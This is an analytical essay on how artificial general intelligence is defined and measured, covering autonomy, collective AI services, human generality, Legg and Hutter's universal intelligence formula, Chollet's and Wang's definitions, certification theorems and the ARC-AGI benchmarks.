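Two of the traps concern meaning. A shared word creates an illusion of consensus, and people then treat a choice about what society should value as purely technical. Two more concern who chooses the goal. In the "goal lottery," researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives, such as the money and prestige that top benchmark scores bring. Experts from other disciplines and the people who will live with the results have little say.

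The trap called bad science is to mistake building a system for testing a hypothesis. An engineer can legitimately build a system and show that it scores higher on a benchmark. It becomes bad science when the engineer presents the score as confirming a hypothesis about intelligence without having said beforehand what result would have counted against it. A vague goal makes this easier, because almost any improvement can pass for a step toward AGI.

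The most original of the six is "generality debt". Programmers speak of technical debt when a shortcut now means more work later. Similarly, a developer who calls a tool general can put off deciding what it is for, how to test it and which kinds of generality are worth having. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning. For example, a system might handle many tasks already, be trainable for any task, or do well on data unlike its training data. Improving it in one of these ways may not improve it in the others. They also cite an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that engineers cannot test a product under its standard operating conditions if its makers advertise it for every environment.

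Their evidence that AI research has these problems is much stronger than their evidence that pursuing AGI causes them. One of their examples, image-recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas, was a narrow product with a practical purpose. Another is the period when the industry invested heavily in expert systems, a kind of specialised software, and neglected the neural networks that later worked better. Generality debt is different because it arises only when someone claims that a system is general.

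They recommend setting many specific goals, having a wider group of people choose them, and spreading computing power more evenly across approaches. They concede that they cannot rule out a reformed version of AGI that avoids the traps. Their main reply is that people usually want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals. That is a good argument against making AGI the only goal, but not against pursuing it as one of many. The practical disagreement is about how much money and computing power it should get.

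If the field must have a single aim, they would choose supporting and benefiting human beings. That aim seems worse than AGI by their own standard of specificity, since people disagree about benefit at least as much as about intelligence. They respond that researchers already have established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of a particular group, such as patients. But those checks work because somebody has picked the group and the need, so they still depend on specific goals.

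### Whether AGI must be autonomous

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly capable at its task but has little generality or autonomy. A self-driving car is much more autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre thinks the combination of all three is especially dangerous because it could replace people and escape their control. He wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three.

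Autonomy adds a third axis to the grid, and Shneiderman's work is a good reason to keep it separate from the other two. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he warned against design that starts from machine autonomy, and cited stock-market flash crashes, deadly failures of autonomous missile systems and fatal accidents with self-driving cars. All of those systems were narrow, so they show that autonomy can kill people without any generality. They are a reason for caution about autonomy in all AI, and only incidentally about AGI.

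Autonomy can also mean either that a machine does a lot automatically or that people have little control over it, and the two need not go together. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, separates automation from human control and recommends high levels of both. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer decides what to photograph and when. An airbag is just as automatic but gives the driver no control, which is appropriate because it has to act within milliseconds.

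The distinction between ability and permission also helps with AGI. A system may be able to finish a month's work alone but still stop for approval every morning because its owner wants it to. It has the ability that OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" seems to describe, but not the permission to use it freely. A system that stops every morning because it would otherwise go wrong lacks that ability. An observer could not distinguish the two systems just by counting how often they stop.

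### Whether AGI must be a single system

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubted that general ability requires a single general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described "comprehensive AI services", in which developers build AI systems for bounded jobs such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of those jobs are part of AI development itself, including collecting data, writing code and testing, so automating them makes new services quicker to build. Eventually a person could ask for help with a task that no existing service covers, and the collection could produce a service for it. The collection would be general because it could be extended in this way, even though each service does a limited job and stops.

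Coordination is the weak point in Drexler's proposal to use AI services instead of a general agent. Someone or something has to break an unfamiliar request into parts, choose the services and notice when the result is wrong. People would do this slowly, and they would be supplying some of the intelligence. An AI system that did it for every kind of request would begin to look like the general agent Drexler wanted to avoid. He could answer that planning is a bounded service too, since a planner can propose a plan, hand it over for review and stop. This is a good answer on safety, because such a planner pursues no goals of its own between requests, but a weaker one on generality, because the planner still has to understand every kind of request.

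In late 2025 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind put forward a related idea, "patchwork AGI". They suggested that general ability might first appear in a network of agents that pass work to one another, even though no single agent is general. One agent might read contracts, another run the statistics and a third check the sums. Similarly, a company can build an airliner that no employee could design alone. But each employee can learn a new job when the work changes, while a patchwork has to achieve general ability using agents that are each narrow. Researchers could test whether it has succeeded by giving it a task outside every agent's speciality and seeing whether it can train or build a new agent without human help.

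Genewein and colleagues also discuss large collectives of AI agents, but as a route from AGI to superintelligence, which they describe as more capable than large organisations of people. Even if teams of strong agents proved far more capable than a single one, that would be little evidence that a team of narrow agents amounts to AGI.

People are not self-contained either. An accountant uses spreadsheets, a historian uses archives, and both learned their trades from other people. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that tools can even be part of a mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down in a notebook, and held that the notebook does for him what memory does for others. Whether or not they are right, hardly anybody could do a modern job without tools, so a strict rule of self-containment would exclude the humans who set the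 standard.

Dropping the requirement entirely also gives silly results. Someone who copies moves from a chess program on a phone could beat Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest player ever, but nobody would call that person a chess genius. An engineer who uses a calculator while designing a bridge, however, deserves credit for the design, because she worked out what to calculate and would notice an absurd answer. Nilsson's "habile" systems are like the engineer, since they would have to learn which tool to use and how.

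A fair comparison needs the same tools on both sides, or at least an account of how they differ. It also matters who made a tool and why. A web browser gives general access to information, whereas a program that developers wrote to solve one particular test contains their solution to it. The comparison should also account for hidden human help. Nilsson describes BigDog, a four-legged robot that could keep its own balance after a hard kick and while crossing an icy car park, but around 2009 it still relied mostly on a human operator to find its way.

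### Whether people are general

Most definitions of AGI use human ability as the measure of generality. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind present-day AI, and his colleagues reject that measure in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution specialised people for surviving in the physical world, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

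Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Magnus Carlsen is about as good as a human can become, yet an ordinary computer can run a program that beats him easily. He is therefore good at chess only compared with other humans, who as a species are bad at it. Walking, by contrast, feels effortless to people but has been hard for engineers to reproduce. They conclude that the human sense of what is easy reflects which skills mattered to our ancestors.

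They also report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 to a similar argument by LeCun. Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment a computer could simulate. He argued that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

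Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain could in principle compute anything, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

People can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules, but that is a poor reason for calling them specialised. A problem with ten yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no answer has 1,024 possible combinations of inputs. A rule has to assign an answer to each combination, so there are 2 to the power of 1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Almost all of those rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody could learn except by memorising them, and nobody would want to.

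Hassabis's argument has a similar weakness. Any laptop is general in that sense too, but somebody has to write its programs, whereas people can often work out a method for themselves. The dispute is about this ability, and the theory of computation doesn't settle how far it extends in people.

Both sides could accept that humans learn an unusually wide range of useful things and are very bad at many others. Goldfeder and colleagues think this makes it a contradiction to call human ability general, and they criticize François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, for saying that it is general only in a limited sense. But people often use "general" in a limited sense. A general store, for example, doesn't sell everything. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the wording of a field's final goal matters, because people who think humans are general may settle for imitating them. That is a fair concern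 about imitation, but it doesn't count against a definition that requires at least human breadth.

They argue for specialisation because resources are limited. A system that spreads its effort over many unrelated tasks should do worse at each than one that concentrates on a few. They connect this with the no-free-lunch theorem, which is roughly the result that no learning method is best for every problem. They cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains because its developers designed it for proteins, and they doubt that a system that folded both proteins and laundry could match a specialist at either.

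The argument depends on how much the tasks have in common. Learning algebra helps with both physics and accountancy, so the same effort can serve both, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can improve performance. They also allow that a broad system might match the specialists if it divided itself into specialised parts. That makes their prediction hard to refute, since they could attribute any broad system's success to specialisation inside it. For a buyer, a system that does everything well is general even if its parts are specialised.

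In place of AGI they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the ability to adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do at all. Despite the emphasis on specialisation, this goal is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. It covers every human task, while the definition in OpenAI's Charter covers only most economically valuable work. It also requires better-than-human results, while under Google DeepMind's definition matching human performance is enough. However, a system does not need to have all the skills at once, since it may learn each one when somebody needs it. Work toward this goal would belong in the same cell of the grid as other research on general learners.

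Goldfeder and colleagues also want to move away from models that write text one token, or piece of a word, at a time. They rely on LeCun's argument that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* tokens in a row are all right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. This calculation predicts failure only if the model can never repair a mistake, and agents can run their code, see that it fails and fix it. Genewein and colleagues mention the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which would be all but impossible if errors accumulated without repair.

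Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This has an advantage over a checklist of skills, which would never be complete. But they deliberately leave open what makes a task useful, and learning speed depends on the task. If one system learned to predict protein structures in a day and to fold laundry in a month, and another did the reverse, somebody would have to decide how much each task counts before calling either system more intelligent.

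## Mathematical definitions of general intelligence

One way to weight tasks is with a mathematical formula. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed one that covers every task a computer could set and gives simpler tasks more weight. Shane Legg is the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the name "AGI", and Marcus Hutter is a computer scientist who had already developed a theory of an ideal agent. They condensed many informal definitions into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that chooses actions, including a person.

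### Universal intelligence

An environment takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern of actions, observations and rewards.

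Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen computer, the reference machine. This length is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity.
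- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. On an IQ test, 10 is the correct answer because the rule behind it is simpler, and the weighting similarly favours agents that expect simple rules.

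A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works, though real environments need much longer programs. It compares a specialist that plays the coin game perfectly but can do nothing else with a generalist that is fairly good at everything.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
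| Market | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.5** | **0.525** |

The generalist scores only slightly higher than the specialist, even though the specialist fails in two of the three environments. With equal weights, the generalist would average 0.6 and the specialist 0.33.

Deep Blue scores poorly under the formula because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and so has little weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, usually repeats the best one and sometimes tries another at random. This ranking is reasonable if the aim is to measure generality, though the basic learner would have little commercial value.

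Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, ranks at the top. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still treat this kind of universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simple environments more weight. The razor is a rule for choosing between explanations of the same data. It does not obviously follow that success in simple environments should count for more than success in complicated ones, such as a hospital. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the weighting makes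 an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that if the reference machine resembled Lisp, a programming language built around lists, problems about lists would have short programs and therefore more weight. A machine more like Prolog, a language for logical rules, would give more weight to problems with a logical structure.

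Suppose a different reference machine swaps the values of K in the toy case, so that the market has K = 1 and the coin game has K = 3. The specialist's score falls from 0.5 to 0.125, while the generalist's stays at 0.525. The generalist scored only slightly more than the specialist before, and now scores over four times as much, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing the reference machine adds at most the length of the translator to K. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter for a description a trillion bits long, but K is in the exponent of the formula, so a ten-bit difference changes a weight about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor when comparing highly intelligent agents on simple reference machines.

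Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how bad the problem could get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to the maximum reward forever or to no reward forever, and choose weights that give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total. Any agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do.

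Leike and Hutter also proved, more generally, that for any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives that strategy a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a machine gives a lot of weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the strategy, then never rewards the agent again. AIXI can score near the minimum if its own reference machine differs from the one used for scoring. They concluded that intelligence measured this way is "entirely subjective".

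Researchers are unlikely to choose such a strange machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machines by looking at how easily machines can imitate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another option is to require a short translator to and from a trusted machine, but someone would still have to choose the trusted machine. Researchers can agree on a sensible one, much as they agree on units, but that choice would be a convention rather than a result of the formula.

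### Why nobody can compute the score

Even with an agreed machine, no program can compute K, the length of a string's shortest program, for every string. If one could, somebody could use it to write a program of, say, 10,000 bits that goes through all possible strings of bits in order, finds the first whose shortest program is longer than a million bits, and prints it. But a 10,000-bit program would then print that string, so its shortest program could not be longer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

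Searching for the shortest program by trial and error fails for a related reason. Some short candidates will still be running no matter how long the search lasts, and no general method can determine which of them will eventually stop. A program that works gives an upper limit on K, but a shorter one may still be found.

Legg and Veness avoided computing K by generating environments at random. If a computer picks each bit of a program at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, the chance of getting any particular program of *n* bits is 2^(−n), so short programs come up more often and the weights don't have to be calculated separately. They used a programming language with eight symbols, plus an extra one for randomness, and threw out the programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, about a tenth of the total.

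They then tested several learning programs, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. An agent that acted at random scored zero, by design. In long trials the others ranked in the expected order, with a practical approximation of AIXI first. The order stayed the same after small changes to the reference machine, which is some evidence that ordinary machines distort the results less than the ones Leike and Hutter deliberately built to do so. But Legg and Veness tried only one basic machine design, and the approximation of AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials.

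*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes an "anytime" test, meant to work for people, animals and machines, that a tester can stop at any point. Stopping early gives a rough score, and continuing improves it. The test replaces Kolmogorov complexity (K) with a measure that a computer can calculate. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) gives one version, which adds the program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its slowest response time. A 20-bit program whose slowest response takes 1,024 steps scores 20 + 10 = 30, while a 25-bit program whose slowest response takes four steps scores 25 + 2 = 27 and counts as simpler.

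Counting time makes the search finite. Once a tester has found a program with a score of 30, any better one must be shorter than 30 bits and respond within about a billion steps. The tester can check all of those over a fixed number of interactions, though this could take an extremely long time.

The anytime test also restricts which environments it uses. Hernández-Orallo's survey *AI Evaluation* (2014) explains that in most environments all agents score the same or get stuck after a few steps. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore wanted environments that separate good agents from bad ones, react immediately and have balanced rewards. The test starts with very simple environments and makes them more complex and faster as the agent succeeds. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes the result as the complexity and speed the agent reaches. Complex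 environments therefore matter more than they do in Legg and Hutter's sum, which should reduce the influence of the reference machine without removing it.

In a prototype intelligence test, people and simple learning programs did the same exercises, with only the presentation differing. According to Legg and Veness, the environments had only three to nine states, and people did no better than Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward it expects from different actions. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly" and suggest several reasons for the result, including that the test did not adapt to the player and that its patterns were too simple.

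The test result could also have been accurate. Legg and Hutter had suggested in 2007 that people might not have much more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. A flaw in the test is more plausible, since it was such a small prototype. But researchers could blame the test confidently only because they already believed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. They were relying on the same judgement that the measure was supposed to improve on.

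### Chollet's definition

Universal intelligence rewards fast learning only indirectly, since a slow learner misses rewards while it learns. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Skill itself is only the output of intelligence under this definition. Priors are whatever the system has built in before it starts, and experience is its practice and training data. Generalisation difficulty is roughly how far the tasks differ from what the system has practised.

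*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the idea as a ratio, with speed of learning on top and experience, knowledge and built-in structure underneath. A simplified version of Chollet's formula for a single task is:

efficiency = (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose Program A and Program B both learn an unfamiliar card game until they win 90 per cent of the time, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each starts with 20 units of relevant knowledge. Program A needs 30 units of practice, so its efficiency is (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (20 + 30) = 0.009. Program B needs 430 units, so its efficiency is (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (20 + 430) = 0.001. The programs would score the same on a test of skill, but by Chollet's standard Program A is nine times as efficient.

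Program B would be no more efficient if its programmers had built in 450 units of knowledge about the game and it had needed no practice. The denominator, which adds knowledge and practice, would be the same. The comparison also depends on what Program A practised. If its practice games were nearly identical to those in the test, the difficulty might be only 0.05 and its efficiency would fall to 0.0009.

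Assigning those numbers to a real system is much harder. Chollet's full definition measures priors, experience and difficulty using program lengths, so it has the same problem of computing K. His ARC benchmarks are a practical substitute. He also ties the scope of tasks to human abilities and thinks a general AI should start with knowledge similar to what people start with. This prevents tiny artificial environments from making up most of the score, but it makes the score depend on Chollet's choice of what counts.

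*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is favorable to Chollet's definition but questions whether the broad, everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. A veteran surgeon who learned slowly may handle an emergency far better than a quick student. Legg and Hutter had similarly asked whether a child, who adapts fast but makes many mistakes, is as intelligent as an adult. Aguilera Briones adds that Chollet's definition does not consider whether a system sets its own goals, so a fast learner that never starts anything unprompted would be rated no lower. This omission doesn't undermine the definition as an account of learning ability, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the definition to cover the autonomy that OpenAI's Charter requires.

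### Wang's definition

In 1995 Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under this definition, an intelligent system has to act before it knows enough and before it has had time to consider everything. Chollet also considers limits, but he counts the knowledge and practice a system uses against it, whereas Wang makes scarcity part of the definition of intelligence.

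Legg and Hutter quote Wang's definition and argue that its mention of limited resources is either unnecessary or wrong. If every real system has limits, the definition need not mention them. If somebody found a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that machines built with it were not intelligent. They also imagine a rat that could learn and solve problems like a person, and say that nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

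The rat is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but Wang's definition does not require that. Chess supports his side better, because with unlimited time and memory, a short program could play perfectly by examining every possible game, without any grasp of strategy. People and practical chess programs cannot do this, so they need good judgement. Legg and Hutter themselves remark that trying a vast number of solutions may eventually work without requiring much intelligence.

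Their formula nevertheless ignores how much computing an agent does between actions. They accept that a huge table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough, because they care about what a system can do. Someone deciding what a machine could replace has reason to agree with them. Wang's definition is more useful to someone building the machine, whose main problem is working within the limits of existing computers. However, his definition as it stands has no scale, so it can't be used to determine which of two adaptable systems is more intelligent.

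### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem is a well-known argument against general learners. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a version in 1997 for methods that search for the best solution. In the version for learning, every method makes the same average number of errors on cases it has not seen, if all possible rules are weighted equally.

For example, a secret rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each of three cards, and a learner has seen that the answer for two of them is "yes". The answer for the third card could still be "yes" or "no". If both are equally likely, the learner will be right half the time whether it continues the pattern, bets against it, or tosses a coin. The same reasoning works for any number of cards.

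The theorem assumes that every rule is equally likely, including the enormous majority that have no pattern. But in the real world, food that was safe yesterday is usually safe today, and a method that expects such regularities will beat one that does not. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to universal intelligence, because their measure gives more weight to simple environments. They accept that another theorem might limit the agents that real computers can run, but say they know of none.

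The theorem rules out a method that beats every other in every possible world. It also implies that any successful learner relies on assumptions and will do badly where those assumptions are false, for example against an opponent who studies its habits and does the opposite of what it predicts. People have the same weakness, so the theorem is a poor reason to think that a machine could not match them.

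High universal intelligence is possible in principle with finite resources, since Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Such an agent could store AIXI's choices for the early steps in a table, because later rewards add very little to the score. But the table would be unimaginably large. Goldfeder and colleagues, who use the theorem to argue for specialisation, also think that high universal intelligence is impossible with finite resources, and they may well be right about any machine that somebody could build.

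### Whether AGI can be certified

In *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), Angshul Majumdar argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, how likely each task is, how to score performance, and a budget of computing and other resources. To count as AGI, the system must then meet nine requirements. Five concern general competence, such as succeeding on a broad range of tasks and learning from earlier ones. The other four are autonomy, tool use, well-judged confidence and obeying constraints.

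Majumdar's short proof that AGI is relative considers a system that does one task well and another badly. The system can pass if the first task is certain to come up, and it fails if the second is. This is an extreme version of the specialist's problem in the toy case. The result is correct but unsurprising, since the same reasoning shows that whether someone is good at exams depends on the exam.

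It also has an exception, which follows from one of Majumdar's own theorems. For a finite set of tasks, the lowest average score a system can get under any weighting equals its score on its worst task. A system that clears the pass mark on every task therefore has a passing average whatever the weights. Mustafa Suleyman's strict standard, matching people at "all tasks", would avoid the choice of weights, although somebody would still have to list the tasks and set the pass mark.

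Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system stop being AGI, but the theorem behind this claim shows only that changes larger than the allowed failure rate can do so. If the standard for breadth is success on 90 per cent of tasks, the proof shifts more than 10 per cent of the probability onto a task the system fails. A system that succeeds 96 per cent of the time would still pass after a shift of 6 per cent, which could at worst lower its success rate to 90 per cent. Only a system already at the pass mark could fail after a tiny change, which is true of any test with a pass mark.

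According to a related theorem, no system can be robust against an unrestricted range of disturbances. The proof works only if the standard for robustness allows no failures. If the standard allows a disturbance to harm up to 10 per cent of tasks, a disturbance that harms 1 per cent does not violate it.

Majumdar uses Rice's theorem, from 1953, to show that no computer program can correctly certify every AGI and reject everything else. Under this theorem, no general method can always determine from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, suppose an agent first runs an unrelated program and behaves intelligently only once that program stops. Certifying the agent would require knowing whether the unrelated program ever stops, and no method can always predict that.

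Majumdar's definition, however, sets a time limit, so an agent cannot wait forever. If the list of tasks is finite, a tester could in principle run the agent on all of them. If the list is endless, a finite number of tasks still accounts for nearly all the probability, so the tester could calculate the success rate to any desired precision. The tester could fail to reach a verdict only if the agent's success rate exactly equalled the pass mark. Rice's theorem is about programs without such limits, so it does not establish Majumdar's conclusion for the agents in the definition.

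Even for unlimited programs, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every one of them. It also applies to whether a program sorts a list correctly, yet programmers have proved that particular sorting programs are correct. An AI that improves itself would not need a perfect certifier either, as it could test whether its successor does better on the work that matters to it.

Majumdar argues separately that no finite set of observations can settle whether a system is AGI for every possible mix of tasks at once. Practical testers need only agree on one mix. If they draw 1,000 tasks from it at random and the system succeeds on 950, its true success rate is very probably between 93 and 97 per cent. This is the same reasoning as in an opinion poll, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the system's code.

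Majumdar's argument does matter in practice, though, because the poll needs a list to draw from, and nobody has a complete list of economically valuable work or cognitive tasks with the right frequency for each. A benchmark of 1,000 coding problems gives a precise result for similar problems, but no margin of error for legal advice. Majumdar is right that a claim to have built AGI should state the tasks and the budget. But calling every AGI timeline a "category error" goes too far, because a forecaster can specify both.

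### What a definition can settle

Universal intelligence is a good answer to critics who say that general intelligence is an incoherent idea. Once someone has chosen a reference machine, every possible agent has a definite score, even if nobody can calculate it. The mathematics also makes explicit some choices that are easy to miss in ordinary language. The toy case, for example, shows how much the meaning of "good at most things" depends on the weights.

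None of these definitions determines whether a particular system is AGI. Legg and Hutter's formula gives a continuous score with no point at which AGI begins, and Chollet's gives a degree of efficiency. Majumdar's definition has pass marks, but the user has to set them. Setting them at the level of a typical adult would require measuring how typical adults perform.

Legg and Hutter compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is roughly a sequence with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so statisticians run a large set of tests and accept that a sequence with a hidden pattern might pass them all. The definition is still useful because it explains why a sequence that passes may not be random and what a better test would look for. Tests of general intelligence could work in the same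 way, but an added difficulty is that the choice of reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, though it doesn't affect which infinite sequences are random.

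## Tests of learning in unfamiliar tasks

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are the main attempt to test whether a system can learn things nobody taught it. François Chollet published the first in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition, and the ARC Prize Foundation has since released two more. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its 2025 contest, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", but by the end of 2026 none of the three was hard for the best AI systems.

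### Grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A very simple puzzle in this style might have these two examples, with G for green and Y for yellow:

```
Input          Output

. G G G .      . G G G .
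. G . G .      . G Y G .
. G G G .      . G G G .

. G G G .      . G G G .
. G . . .      . G . . .
. G G G .      . G G G .
```

In one puzzle, the rule is to fill any space that green completely encloses. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as what an object is and how inside differs from outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles does not help.

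*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report on its newest benchmark, also gives the history of the older ones. In 2020 the winner of a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best score reached 53.5 per cent through test-time training, in which a model trains further on each puzzle's examples before it answers. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that need several steps of reasoning. They take people about 300 seconds each on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

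In 2025, the best Kaggle entry on ARC-AGI-2 solved 24 per cent of the hidden puzzles, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle according to ARC Prize (2025). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the next year with 91.25 per cent and that three other teams passed 85 per cent.

Contestants must run their systems offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. It used a freely available model, compressed to run on four graphics processors for twelve hours. Several agents separately wrote and tested candidate programs for turning the input grids into the output grids, and another agent inspected and revised their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single one.

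General-purpose models have scored even higher. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Both benchmarks are now saturated, meaning the best systems score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

A high score from a general-purpose model is better evidence of general ability than one from a Kaggle entry, because Kaggle contestants design their systems around the puzzles and so supply some of the intelligence themselves. But general-purpose models may have trained on many similar puzzles. The puzzle files represent each colour by a number. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not mention ARC or explain the numbers, yet the model's reasoning correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC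 material.

The technical report describes how a developer could give a model such practice. The model invents new puzzles, solves them and checks the solutions, and the developer trains it on the successful reasoning, perhaps repeating this millions of times. A test puzzle is then so similar to ones the model has practised that it needs little or no new learning. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with both benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers but doesn't prevent this kind of practice.

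### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. At launch, AI models were told little more than that they were playing a game and should try to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

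ARC Prize designed the games to test four abilities:

- **Exploration** is acting to get information, for example by pressing each key to see what moves.
- **Modelling** is turning those observations into rules that predict what will happen next.
- **Goal-setting** is working out what to aim for when nobody has said what counts as winning.
- **Planning and execution** is finding a series of moves that reaches the goal, and changing it when something unexpected happens.

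To keep the games different, the designers used a practical relative of Kolmogorov complexity. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and keeps the other 110 secret, using 55 to test commercial models and 55 for its competition. The secret games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics by design.

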